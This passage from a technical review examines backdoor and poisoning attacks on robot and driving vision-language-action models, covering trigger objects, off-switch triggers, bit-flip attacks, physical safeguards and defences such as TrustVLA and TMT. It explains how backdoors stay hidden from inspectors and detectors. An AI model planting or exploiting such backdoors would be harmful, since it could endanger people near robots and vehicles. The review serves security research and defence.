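Overall, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, or 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 68%. This was close to its 60% success rate on ordinary tasks. BackdoorVLA had reached 50% on a real arm, but its trigger required an added word as well as an object, while this attack only required a person to put a cup on the table.

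The researchers tested only familiar scenes, not new rooms or arrangements. They also don't report what happens with other blue cups, though a user could easily leave one nearby.

For someone checking a dataset, two demonstrations in 202 are easy to miss. A reviewer who watches 20 at random has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two:

$$1-\frac{182\times181}{202\times201}\approx0.19$$

The reviewer would have to watch 138 of them to raise that chance to 90%. Watching all 202 is feasible and would probably expose this attack, because the recorded movement plainly doesn't match the instruction. Watching every demonstration is much less feasible in a collection of a million.

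### Backdoors with an off switch

The attacks in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* add a second condition to the trigger. In the simplest version with an off switch, the arm's starting pose activates the backdoor only if the instruction contains a particular marker. A different marker keeps the robot's behaviour normal even in that pose. Another version also requires a faint pattern in the camera image.

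These two versions produced the planted movement in 63 to 71% of test frames recorded from two SO-100 arm tasks. With the off marker, they never produced it, and 86 to 95% of the predicted movements were close to normal. A third version used no markers and was meant to activate only when both the pose and the image pattern were present. It worked on one task but not on the other, where an incomplete trigger activated it slightly more often (46%) than the full one (43%).

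These were open-loop tests with 20% of the demonstrations poisoned. The planted movements were small, and it isn't clear that they would have made a real robot fail. When Syeda and Elmahallawy moved the attacks to OpenVLA and LIBERO data, the success rates were lower, at 24 to 50% for the two versions with an off switch. OpenVLA doesn't read joint angles directly, so they wrote the pose into the prompt as text.

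They also filmed a real arm, a DOFBOT Pro, drifting off course with one marker and working normally with the other. But they had scripted those movements, and no backdoored model controlled the arm, so the film illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it works on hardware.

The attacker in these experiments needs unusual access. An outsider can't normally change a robot's joint readings, camera pixels and instructions together, but an insider or a dishonest supplier might be able to. They could also add the off marker to the robot's standing instructions during an inspection and remove it afterwards.

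For testing, the idea of combining triggers matters more than the success rates. Suppose an inspector wants to try 50 objects, 20 starting poses and 100 phrases. Checking them one at a time takes 170 tests. If a backdoor needs one of each, the inspector has 100,000 combinations to try and learns very little from a clean result in the 170 tests. An inspector who finds a suspicious reaction also has to keep the wording of the instruction fixed while repeating the test, or the reaction may disappear.

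### Other ways in

An attacker can also target the tools that produce training data. A world model predicts what a robot would see after an action, and developers can use its output to train a robot without recording every example. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes how manipulated images can corrupt this output so that a robot policy trained on it learns a backdoor. The attacker places a trigger object in the demonstration scene and does not modify the policy directly. A developer who checked only the original recordings and the training code could therefore miss where the bad examples entered.

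Zhao and colleagues tested their attack FlipVLA, which changes 68 stored bits, on OpenVLA-OFT and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, 68 bits is about one in every 1.6 billion. The models already contain signals that respond to objects such as a red mug, and the altered bits isolate one of those signals and increase its influence on the robot's movements.

Across both models and the four LIBERO suites, task success with the mug in view fell to between 0 and 10%. Without added objects, success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The attack scored 90 to 100% on BadVLA's formula. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 bits at random instead, OpenVLA-OFT failed every task with or without the mug, so the result depends on which bits are flipped.

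All of this evidence comes from simulation. Anyone could put a red mug on a table, but flipping the bits is much harder, because an attacker on a real machine would have to change many specific bits without disturbing others. The researchers mention Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, but they didn't use it to plant the backdoor. Someone with permission to edit the weight file could make the same changes far more easily.

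Either way, the model could pass every test before deployment, including tests with the red mug, and acquire the backdoor the next day. Comparing the stored file with a trusted copy would reveal edits to the file, but not bits that changed after the computer loaded the model. To rule out this attack, an operator would also have to check the weights in memory while the robot is in service.

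## What stands between a triggered model and physical harm

A backdoor changes a model's output, but it hurts someone only if the machine acts on that output and every safeguard in between fails. Let A mean that the trigger activates the backdoor, C that the dangerous command reaches the wheels or joints, and H that the resulting movement injures someone. When the trigger is present, the probability of an injury caused by the backdoor is

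$$P(A)\times P(C\mid A)\times P(H\mid A,C)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". An attack success rate measured on photographs, like the 92% for the red balloon, estimates only the first factor. If a planner let half of the dangerous commands through and the brakes failed to prevent an injury in 5% of those cases, to invent some figures, the result would be about 2.3%.

The last two factors depend on how the trigger affects the safeguards. A collision checker that misses one ordinary hazard in a thousand might miss nearly every hazard if the trigger deceives it too. Safeguards are therefore most useful when they share neither training data nor components with the model they check.

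### Which machines give the model control

The Chinese carmaker XPeng sells cars driven by a VLA. Its VLA 2.0 turns camera input directly into driving decisions, without the usual separate modules for perception, planning and control, according to MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina*, an Italian road test. The company began rolling out the system across its range on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Private owners get it as Level 2 assistance, so the driver must supervise the car at all times.

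XPeng is also testing robotaxis that run the same VLA. In August 2026 it got permission to test them on designated roads in Guangzhou with no safety operator in the driver's seat, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段* (2026). The permit is for "remote" testing, so staff probably still supervise from elsewhere.

The newest version of XPeng's model keeps a 30-second memory of the car's surroundings, while Alpamayo's four pictures per camera span about a third of a second. A model with the longer memory could in principle learn a whole overtaking manoeuvre as a trigger, like the triggers Chen, Feng and colleagues used against simpler driving agents.

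Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives its VLM less control. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to reroute. A separate component, the World Decoder, generates the trajectory. An independent AI-based safety system then monitors every proposed trajectory, according to Waymo (2026).

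A backdoored VLM in this design could influence the route but would not steer the car itself. However, the World Decoder receives the VLM's output and produces signals for validating trajectories, so the protection depends partly on how much the safety system relies on those signals.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and the executive's example was hallucination, not backdoors. But a separate check can help with both problems, because it can flag a dangerous trajectory without identifying the cause.

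The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA software in which an end-to-end AI system does most of the driving and a classical safety system runs in parallel. On its product page, NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as part of the end-to-end system. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes it as a large "teacher" model that engineers distil into a smaller one for the car. Both descriptions could be accurate if the car runs a distilled version.

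There is less evidence about robots. XPeng uses the same foundation model in its humanoid robot IRON and says IRON can complete complex tasks without remote control. The backdoor studies used research or industrial robot arms in controlled tests. Li, Yin and colleagues discuss VLAs for homes, factories and hospitals, but many of their examples are research systems.

### From "accelerate" to a collision

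Suppose a driving VLM sees a pedestrian with a red balloon and recommends sudden acceleration. In a car where the VLM only gives advice, a conventional planner could reject the recommendation because someone is in the way. Ni and colleagues didn't include a planner in their tests.

*StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) tests a backdoor in a VLM that guides a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The VLM chooses the robot's next destination from a map, a list of objects and pressure readings from its feet. Other software validates the destination, plans a path and moves the legs. The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes that the robot detects underfoot, and the backdoor makes the VLM choose destinations near a blue cylinder that represents a person.

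In an offline test, the model chose the dangerous destination in 61 of 80 cases with the trigger, 6 of 80 cases with other irregular contact, such as bumping into a wall, and 1 of 80 ordinary cases. In simulated demonstrations, the robot then walked towards the cylinder, so neither the validation nor the path planner prevented the change of direction.

This is probably because empty floor beside a person is a valid destination. A planner that checks whether a route is clear has no basis for rejecting its endpoint. An order to accelerate into a pedestrian should be easier to reject, because the pedestrian blocks the route. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure collisions or the robot's final distance from the cylinder, so their study doesn't show whether collision avoidance would have stopped the robot in time.

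A VLA that produces the trajectory itself may still fail to notice the pedestrian and brake when the trigger is present, since such a model can fail to avoid obstacles even without a backdoor. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) inserted a stationary vehicle into 24 simulated reconstructions of driving scenes and let a model without a backdoor replan repeatedly as it approached. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was there.

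Automatic emergency braking is the next safeguard, and it has to act quickly. Let v be the car's speed, a its acceleration under the planted command, b its deceleration under full braking and t the time before the brakes take over. The car then needs a distance of

$$d = vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2+\frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}$$

to stop. The first two terms are the distance travelled while accelerating, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. Suppose that the car is moving at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, that it accelerates at 3 m/s² and that it can brake at 8 m/s². It stops in time only if the brakes take over within about 1.1 seconds.

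A human driver would probably be too slow. *VidDoS* allows 2.72 seconds for a takeover, and in that time this car would have travelled about 34 metres. Checking for hands on the wheel doesn't solve the problem either. In China, an alarm sounds if an XPeng driver's hands are off the wheel for more than 25 seconds, according to Il Messaggero's *XPeng, la futura P7 a guida autonoma*. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 350 metres in that time.

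None of the driving results described so far measures how often an independent emergency brake or an alert driver would have prevented a collision. The closest real-world test is by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, whose self-driving chassis hit a cardboard box in eight of ten runs. Nothing on the vehicle stopped it in time, but a test chassis may lack the protections of a production car. In the simulated tests by Chen, Feng and colleagues, the attacked model controlled the steering and throttle directly.

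The same safeguards also have to work against triggers that affect other parts of the system. *BadDreamer* removes a rider from the predicted video that the planner uses, so a planner that relies on that video alone has no rider to avoid. A brake with its own radar could still detect the rider. *BADControl* plants its backdoor in the controller below the planner, so checking the planned trajectory would not help.

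### From a trigger to a dropped, striking or misplaced object

A robot arm can do harm by hitting someone, dropping something, or putting a dangerous object in the wrong place. The usual safeguards work best at preventing the arm from hitting someone.

Industrial safety standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, set requirements for force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. Li, Yin and colleagues conclude that a factory can't use a VLA as an unrestricted controller and has to connect it to certified safety mechanisms. One additional protection is a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one:

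$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a\in\Omega}\ \|a-a_{\text{model}}\|^2$$

Here a_model is the VLA's command and Ω is the set of commands that keep the arm within safe limits. If the model commands the gripper to move 10 centimetres towards a hand that is 6 centimetres away, a filter with a 2-centimetre margin would let it move only 4 centimetres. The calculation doesn't involve the trigger, so it works the same whether the bad command comes from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

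If the arm still makes contact, a compliant controller can limit the force by acting like a spring. Once the arm is pressing steadily, the force is F = Kx, where K is the stiffness and x is the distance between the arm's actual and target positions. With an assumed stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a target 10 centimetres beyond the point of contact, the force would be 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. A person may tolerate that force from a padded gripper but not from the point of a knife.

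Limits on force and speed do much less to prevent drops. Opening a gripper requires little force and no unusual speed, so DropVLA's planted action could pass both checks. A rule that allowed the gripper to open only over approved places might help, but enforcing it would require information about what the robot is holding and where it is safe to put that object down.

Small errors can also stay within the limits. Li, Yin and colleagues give the curve that *SilentDrift* uses for its planted error:

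$$s(\tau)=6\tau^5-15\tau^4+10\tau^3$$

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the error grows smoothly from zero to its full size. Its peak rate of growth is 1.875 times the average. If the arm drifted 8 millimetres in one second along this curve, the error would add at most 15 millimetres per second to the arm's speed, too little to push it past most speed limits. A detector for sudden jerks would also miss it.

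Misplacement is even harder to stop, because every movement may be safe. When the arm tested by Huang, Chen and colleagues put a blue cup on a plate instead of doing its assigned task, no force or collision limit would have stopped it. The same would be true if an arm placed a knife gently on a sofa. Stopping this requires a person, or software that compares the robot's actions with the user's request.

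Human supervision may be most useful against the long, attacker-chosen behaviours that otherwise seem most worrying. Someone who sees an arm pick up a knife for no reason may have several seconds to press the emergency stop. But when a gripper opens within 0.05 seconds, as in DropVLA's simulated tests, the object is falling before anyone can react.

Studies on real robots show that some triggered commands reach the motors, but they do not measure how much a certified safety system would reduce the harm. Some research arms stop when they meet unexpected resistance, but the papers record failed tasks and completed planted actions, not injuries prevented by such a stop. Li, Zhao and colleagues show an arm crashing into a rubbish bin because of an adversarial patch, not a backdoor. In another of their tests, an arm with the backdoor from *TabVLA*, the first version of DropVLA, let go of a piece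 of fried chicken halfway through its task.

### Are the ways in plausible?

A laboratory or a small robotics company would most plausibly get a backdoored model by downloading a checkpoint. *TrustVLA* assumes a user who downloads an open model that somebody has already compromised and runs it without retraining. This could also happen with driving models, because anyone can download the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

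A tampered copy would have to go through more steps before it controlled a production car. One of these may be distillation, in which the carmaker trains a smaller model to imitate the large model's outputs. If the training images never include the trigger, those outputs may never show the planted behaviour, and the smaller model may not learn it. This is an inference, since the attack experiments described here didn't include distillation, but it is one reason to be cautious about extending their results to production cars.

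A single compromised vision-language encoder can pass its backdoor to every task that uses it, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). XPeng uses one foundation model for cars and humanoid robots, so a backdoor in that model could similarly affect both, although a trigger learned in one machine might not produce harmful movement in the other.

Poisoning shared robot data is also plausible, but the low poisoning rates in the experiments can be misleading. Two manipulated demonstrations among 202 are about 1%, but the same rate in OpenVLA's training data, which has about 970,000 demonstrations, would require roughly 9,800. An attacker might need fewer if the absolute number mattered more than the percentage, but the robot studies don't show that it does. Poisoning the smaller dataset that an owner uses for fine-tuning looks much easier.

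XPeng's driving data would be harder for an outsider to poison. Its model trained on 100 million clips of extreme driving situations, according to MotorBox, so poisoning 1% of them would take a million clips. Il Messaggero attributes VLA 2.0's strength partly to XPeng developing the software, hardware and training in-house. An insider is a more realistic attacker than someone who uploads files to a public dataset.

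Outsourced training creates two risks. In *BadVLA*'s scenario, the company that trains the model is dishonest. Li, Yin and colleagues describe an attacker who, as a customer, submits poisoned data to an honest training service. The service usually trains by adding a small set of new weights to a large model, and the attacker needs no access to the original weights. The result could be the same for anyone who later uses the finished model.

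Carmakers also buy complete systems from one another. Volkswagen will be the first partner to adopt XPeng's driving system, according to Il Messaggero. Ni and colleagues imagine an untrustworthy supplier who would exploit this kind of dependence, although nothing suggests that XPeng's system contains a backdoor.

### No confirmed incident so far

Researchers planted every backdoor described here to study it. Li, Yin and colleagues list seven training-time attacks from 2025 and 2026 on VLAs, all from research papers. The attack papers, surveys, company pages and press reports cited here contain no confirmed case of a backdoored driving or robot model in ordinary use.

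These sources are weak evidence that no such case exists, because they don't amount to a search of crash databases, recall notices, court records or security advisories. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary failure. If a car's model sometimes drives into stationary vehicles even without a backdoor, investigators would have little reason to suspect a backdoor after another such collision.

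### Would an attacker bother with a backdoor?

Someone who wants to misdirect a robot could print an adversarial patch instead of interfering with its training. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "more realistic threat model" because the attacker needs no access to the victim's training process. The attacker can also choose a new target by computing another patch, while someone using a backdoor would usually have to retrain the model.

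*TRAP* attacks VLAs that produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to grasp, before moving. It uses a patch, which can look like a tablecloth, to change this plan. The user might ask for a carrot, but the robot marks the knife and then reaches for it. In simulation, the method made three models carry out the attacker's task in 53% of trials on average. A patch designed only to change the movement commands succeeded in 5%.

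The researchers then tested printed patches with a real robot arm. When nothing was on top of the patch, it changed at least one planning step in 13 of 15 trials, and the arm completed the attacker's task in 5. When objects were on top, two versions of the patch succeeded in 19 and 17 of 50 trials.

The attacker still needs a copy of the model to design the patch, and may need to measure the camera's viewpoint and colours. A patch designed for one version of a model also works less well on related versions. In tests by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, success fell from 48% to 18% for MolmoAct and from 33% to 9% for InstructVLA. Fine-tuning a public checkpoint might therefore weaken the patch, as it does some backdoors.

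Li, Zhao and colleagues reply that only a backdoor can add behaviour the model lacked. That is a real advantage in principle, especially for long tasks. But the planted sequences in their simulated tests came from the benchmark's ordinary demonstrations, so their results show that a backdoor can make the model start a long task at the wrong time, not that it can teach the model a wholly new skill.

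On real robot arms, targeted backdoors succeed somewhat more often (50% for BackdoorVLA and 57.5% for the attack by Huang, Chen and colleagues) than the patches in *TRAP* (33 to 38%). The models and tasks differ too much for these results to settle the dispute. *TRAP* does weaken the older view that patches mostly make robots fail or freeze, at least for models that plan before they move.

For a robot that runs a known public model, an adversarial patch seems a more immediate threat than a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't first have to get someone to adopt a tampered model. A backdoor could be worse if one supplier's model runs on thousands of machines, because an ordinary object such as a mug could then trigger any of them, and nobody at the scene would need technical knowledge. Both attacks are much harder for an outsider if the weights and training data are private.

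### How close each trigger has come to the real world

The table groups the main triggers by the most realistic test of each, with real vehicles and robots at the top and edited images at the bottom. The order does not reflect how successful or dangerous the attacks are. Unless otherwise noted, percentages are shares of triggered trials or inputs. Papers define success differently; *State Backdoor*, for example, counts any failed task as a successful attack.

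| Most realistic test | Trigger | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle | Picture of a dog and a word in the request | Hit a box in 8 of 10 runs | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
| Real vehicle | Two traffic cones (lane detector, not a VLM) | Left the road and hit trees; no success rate | Han and colleagues |
| Real robot | Extra blue cup | Did the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials | Huang, Chen and colleagues |
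| Real robot | Blue cube and an added word | Did the attacker's task in 50% | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
| Real robot | Arm's starting pose | Failed its task in 89.5–98.3% | *State Backdoor* |
| Real robot | Blue block, pen or yellow CD | Carried out the altered command in 17–56% on average | *TrojanRobot* |
| Real robot | Blue mug, after clean retraining | Task success fell from 28% to 5% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |
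| Real robot | Lid on a cup, bag or watch | Missed objects; no success rate | An and colleagues |
| Real photographs | Balloon, football or traffic cone | Recommended the planted action for 65–92% | Ni and colleagues |
| Simulation | Box with a toxic label | Did the attacker's task in 58% (OpenVLA) or 97% (π0) | Zhou, Xiao and colleagues |
| Simulation | Red mug | Task success fell to 0–5% | *BadVLA* |
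| Simulation | Kitchen knife or vase | Completed the planted action in 59–81% (open models) | Zhan and colleagues |
| Simulation | Two cars passing together (not a VLM) | Failed every journey when the planted action was a left turn | Chen, Feng and colleagues |
| Simulation | Stones or spikes underfoot | Chose a destination near a stand-in for a person in 61 of 80 cases | Zhang, Obidov and Yang |
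| Edited video | Delivery rider in yellow | Planned to continue forward in 86% | *BadDreamer* |
| Edited images | Graffiti and a question in Chinese | Began with the planted text in 75–100% | *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* |
| Edited images | Reflection of an object | Added the planted passage in 5–34% on average | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| Edited robot recordings | Starting pose and a faint image pattern | Worked on one of two tasks | Syeda and Elmahallawy |

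## Defences, from retraining to runtime detection

Speed limits, collision checks and emergency brakes restrict what a machine can do once a trigger appears, but they leave the backdoor in the model. Researchers have tried to remove backdoors with further training, erase triggers from the camera image, and detect when a trigger takes effect. Almost all of this work concerns robots.

### Retraining on clean examples

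Further training on clean examples can weaken a backdoor because it changes the weights without reinforcing the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. Ni and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 with the football backdoor, using 600 to 3,000 clean images from the rear cameras in nuScenes. The attack's success rate generally fell as the number of images rose, and with 3,000 images it was close to zero for both braking and acceleration.

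They argue that the remedy is unrealistic for a car company that relies on an outside supplier's VLM, since it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. But 3,000 images is a small dataset, and a company adapting a purchased model to its own cars would probably use more. A better reason for caution is that the test covered one trigger in one model and measured only the attack, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model still gave good advice on ordinary roads.

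In *BadVLA*, by contrast, the backdoor seems to have survived fine-tuning intact. The researchers planted it in OpenVLA using one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned the model on another. The model could do none of the new tasks before fine-tuning and completed 70 to 100% of them afterwards. Its attack scores on those tasks were 71 to 100%. As in the paper's ablation, the lower scores reflect worse performance without the trigger, since the model never succeeded with the trigger in view.

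The location of the backdoor may explain the difference. Ni and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder frozen while planting their backdoor, so it had to be in the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. Clean retraining normally changes both. BadVLA puts its backdoor in the vision part, which later fine-tuning may barely change. The retraining data also differed. The clean driving images came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones, whereas the robot had to learn new tasks.

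This explanation is only an inference, because nobody has applied the same retraining to both attacks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that BadVLA lost much of its effect after their own clean fine-tuning, so whether the backdoor survives evidently depends on how the owner trains the model.

### Distorted images and pruned neurons

Another simple defence is to degrade every camera image slightly to try to destroy the trigger. With the strongest JPEG compression that BadVLA tested, the robot completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks and the attack score was 97.7%. With the heaviest random noise, the figures were 91.3% and 94.1%. The small drop in the attack score again comes from worse ordinary performance.

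*TrustVLA* repeats both tests, compression and noise, with 500 trials in each suite against BadVLA and INFUSE, the attack designed to survive retraining. Neither distortion stopped either attack, and the robot never completed a task when the trigger was present. This is unsurprising, because compression and noise mostly affect fine detail, and a mug is still recognisable in a grainy picture. Noise also harmed the robot's performance without the trigger, cutting the BadVLA model's success on long tasks from 94% to 85%. Distortion did little against *TrojanRobot* either.

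Pruning removes neurons that seem to contribute little on clean data, in case the backdoor uses them. When the TrustVLA team pruned a model with the INFUSE backdoor, the model failed all 500 ordinary trials in the Spatial suite, so the trigger no longer made a difference.

The widest comparison of general remedies comes from an attack paper. The full title of *ATAAT*, published in July 2026, describes a "tuning framework against backdoor attacks", which sounds like a defence, but the framework plants backdoors. It has two versions:

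- An attacker who can only supply data puts a visible object in each poisoned image and adds faint, computed noise. The noise is meant to prevent the gradient interference described earlier. With 5% of the data poisoned, simulated robots carried out the attacker's action in 84 to 86% of triggered trials and completed 89 to 90% of ordinary tasks.
- An attacker who can change the weights finds neurons that are almost inactive during ordinary tasks and trains only those. The attack then succeeded in 73 to 75% of triggered trials, and the robots completed 78 to 79% of ordinary tasks.

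Chen, Long and colleagues tested six defences against the second version in a separate task, with a red cup as the trigger.

| Defence | Method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.5% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine image detail | 91.6% |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the image | 87.9% |
| RoboGuard | Checks a robot's plans against safety rules | 78.5% |
| Neuron pruning | Removes selected neurons | 73.4% |
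| SafeVLA | Trains the model under safety constraints | 65.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | Interrupts abnormal internal activity | 45.2% |

The attack still worked almost three times in four after pruning, even though pruning usually targets little-used neurons like those that hold the backdoor. Circuit Breakers did best because those neurons are normally almost inactive, so they stand out when the trigger activates them. According to *ATAAT*, an attacker could respond by training the backdoor so that its internal activity resembles normal activity. The comparison lists only attack success, so it doesn't show how much each defence interfered with ordinary work.

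Chen, Long and colleagues also adapted two older detectors, STRIP and Activation Clustering. Both raised many false alarms, because a robot's ordinary images and movements vary much more than the inputs to an image classifier.

### Erasing the trigger from the image

In February, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) presented a more selective defence, Bera, in *When Attention Betrays*. It relies on the model's attention maps to try to find the trigger and paint over it before the VLA uses the image. In their backdoored models, clean and triggered images produced similar maps in the early layers, but in the later layers attention moved from the task's objects to the trigger.

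Bera works in four steps.

1. The owner records the features of image regions during successful runs without a trigger, and calculates their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they normally vary.
2. For each region j of a new image, with features b_j, Bera calculates a distance from normal and flags the region if the distance is above a threshold:

$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b_j-\mu)$$

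3. It sorts the regions into six groups according to their attention in the deeper layers and selects the group with the most.
4. It masks the regions selected by both tests. A decoder fills the gaps using the rest of the picture, and the VLA acts on the repaired image.

Requiring both tests makes sense because the can the robot has to grasp attracts attention but has normal features, while a shadow may have odd features but attract little attention. The choice of six groups is harder to justify. The researchers matched it to the arm's six joints, which have no obvious connection to the number of groups in an image.

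Bera doesn't retrain the VLA, but the owner has to fine-tune the decoder on images from the robot's own tasks and needs access to the model's internal features. Bera also assumes that the trigger covers a limited part of the image.

The tests used real robots, two VLAs and four tasks, such as grasping a drinks can and shaking hands. The planted behaviours included hitting a teddy bear and colliding with the table. In the main test, the trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. Each figure below is an average over four tasks, with 30 trials per task.

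| Model | Ordinary success, without → with Bera | Attack success, without → with Bera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.5% → 80.0% | 93.3% → 5.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 87.5% → 85.8% | 93.3% → 8.3% |

DeDe, the best of six older methods, still left attack success rates of 49% and 39%. It also reconstructs the image, but masks parts of it at random, so it may remove the can and leave the checkerboard.

The robot sometimes failed its task even when the defence blocked the attack. With the checkerboard in view, DexGraspVLA completed 74% of its tasks when defended by Bera and 34% when defended by DeDe. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. This is worrying because an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion would choose an object like that.

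Li, Fu and colleagues trained their backdoors with a poisoning rate of 30%, far higher than in most recent attacks. They do not report how long Bera takes to run. Each of their demonstrations pairs a single picture, taken before the arm moves, with a whole sequence of joint positions. A VLA that takes a new picture every few commands would need many more repairs per task.

### Testing each suspicious region

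In July, several of the same researchers published *TrustVLA*, which adds a check before it edits the picture. It temporarily masks a suspicious region and tests whether the model's internal activity returns to normal.

The measurements start with what the researchers call evidence. They pass the features of each image region, at each layer, through the model's output layer, which gives one number for each of its V possible output tokens. The evidence E is the sum of the exponentials of those numbers. The uncertainty is then

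$$\text{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

which approaches one half when there is almost no evidence and zero when there is a lot. When a trigger is present, this uncertainty becomes nearly uniform across the image. TrustVLA combines several such measurements into a risk score R, and sets an alarm threshold τ slightly above the scores seen in a small set of clean runs.

If the score of an image X passes the threshold, TrustVLA looks for regions whose attention is much higher in the later layers than in the model overall. It masks small groups of these regions one at a time. A group S can count as the trigger only if

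$$R\big(M_S(X)\big)\le\tau$$

where M_S(X) is the image with S masked. TrustVLA then fills in the chosen group from its surroundings and passes the result to the VLA. The group can cover at most 16 of the image's 256 regions, or about 6%.

In a separate test on BadVLA, the full method restored 88% of triggered runs, while choosing regions by attention alone, without the extra check, restored 74%.

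In the main simulated tests, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA and in all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. With the trigger in view, average task success rose from zero to 90% for BadVLA and 94% for INFUSE. Success on ordinary tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended model's. Recovery was poorest on the suite of long tasks, where the scenes are more cluttered and filling in the trigger can damage the image of something the robot needs to see.

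The real-robot test used a six-joint arm running π0.5, with a BadVLA backdoor planted in the model and a purple block as the trigger. Each number is out of 30 trials.

| Condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored model, purple block | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored model, purple block, TrustVLA on | 15 | 24 |

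TrustVLA recovered most of the performance the robot lost when the trigger was present. However, even without the trigger, the backdoored robot was much worse than the clean one at the strawberry task, so an owner with a clean model for comparison might have rejected it. The published results don't include trials with TrustVLA on and no purple block, so they don't show how often the defence would disrupt a real robot's ordinary work.

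Running TrustVLA on clean images added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each request for new commands, which otherwise took a little over 100. With a trigger in view, the average rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds, but this average hides a longer pause. For BadVLA in the Spatial suite, the search for the trigger apparently ran on only 7.5% of requests. If it accounts for all of the increase, each search took about

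$$\frac{49.2-17.6}{0.075}\approx 420\ \text{milliseconds}$$

That delay is acceptable for a robot arm that can hold still while it waits, but it is long for an arm already moving towards somebody's hand.

If no small region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA is meant to stop and report a problem. The researchers intend this for filters over the whole image and for triggers that are part of an object the robot needs, but they didn't test it with either.

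The TrustVLA paper also tests an attacker who knows about the defence and trains BadVLA with an added penalty that pushes its triggered activity towards the clean pattern. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 50 runs at each of two penalty strengths. A determined attacker could try many more variations, and the paper does not claim that TrustVLA is robust against one.

### Detecting a backdoor during a new task

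A detector trained only on runs of a robot putting soup in a basket may flag any new task as suspicious. *TMT*, which appeared in October, is meant to avoid this by combining two detectors. Both are trained on trigger-free runs of the backdoored model, so the owner doesn't need a clean model or any knowledge of the trigger.

One detector learns what the tokens entering the model's main network normally look like, given those from the previous request. The other learns how they normally change between layers. If H_ℓ is the set of token features at layer ℓ, and σ_ℓ is a scaling factor, the change is

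$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

The detector predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ, and a large error suggests that the model is processing the scene unusually. TMT raises an alert if either detector's score exceeds its threshold.

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on long simulated tasks. The detectors were trained on three tasks and tested on others. The TMT team also ran TrustVLA under the same conditions. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered runs detected, then the percentage of clean runs with a false alarm.

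| Backdoor | TMT | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, white patch | 100 / 0.6 | 100 / 0.6 |
| GoBA, box with a toxic label | 83.4 / 8.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 |
| DropVLA, red dot and a word | 73.6 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA but failed on the two attacks that make a robot do something specific. It did poorly on them even when the clean runs covered all the tasks, so unfamiliar tasks weren't the only problem. The TMT team suggests that GoBA is hard for anomaly detectors because picking up and moving a box looks like ordinary work. Their result is a reason not to judge a defence by its performance on BadVLA, but they adapted the rival methods themselves and describe the comparison as post hoc, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

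The figures for new tasks also depend on a run that an owner may not have: one on a familiar task that the first detector has flagged as suspicious. TMT needs this run to set up the second detector, which monitors only the pair of neighbouring layers where the run looks most abnormal. The backdoor therefore has to activate once before TMT is fully set up. Until then, the owner has only the first detector, which on its own found just 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15% of DropVLA runs on new tasks.

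TMT can also be slow. It typically detected GoBA at the first request after the trigger appeared, but took nearly six requests on average to detect DropVLA, or about 45 commands at eight per request. In the DropVLA paper's simulated tests, the attack opened the gripper almost at once, so a robot could drop a held object well before TMT raised the alarm.

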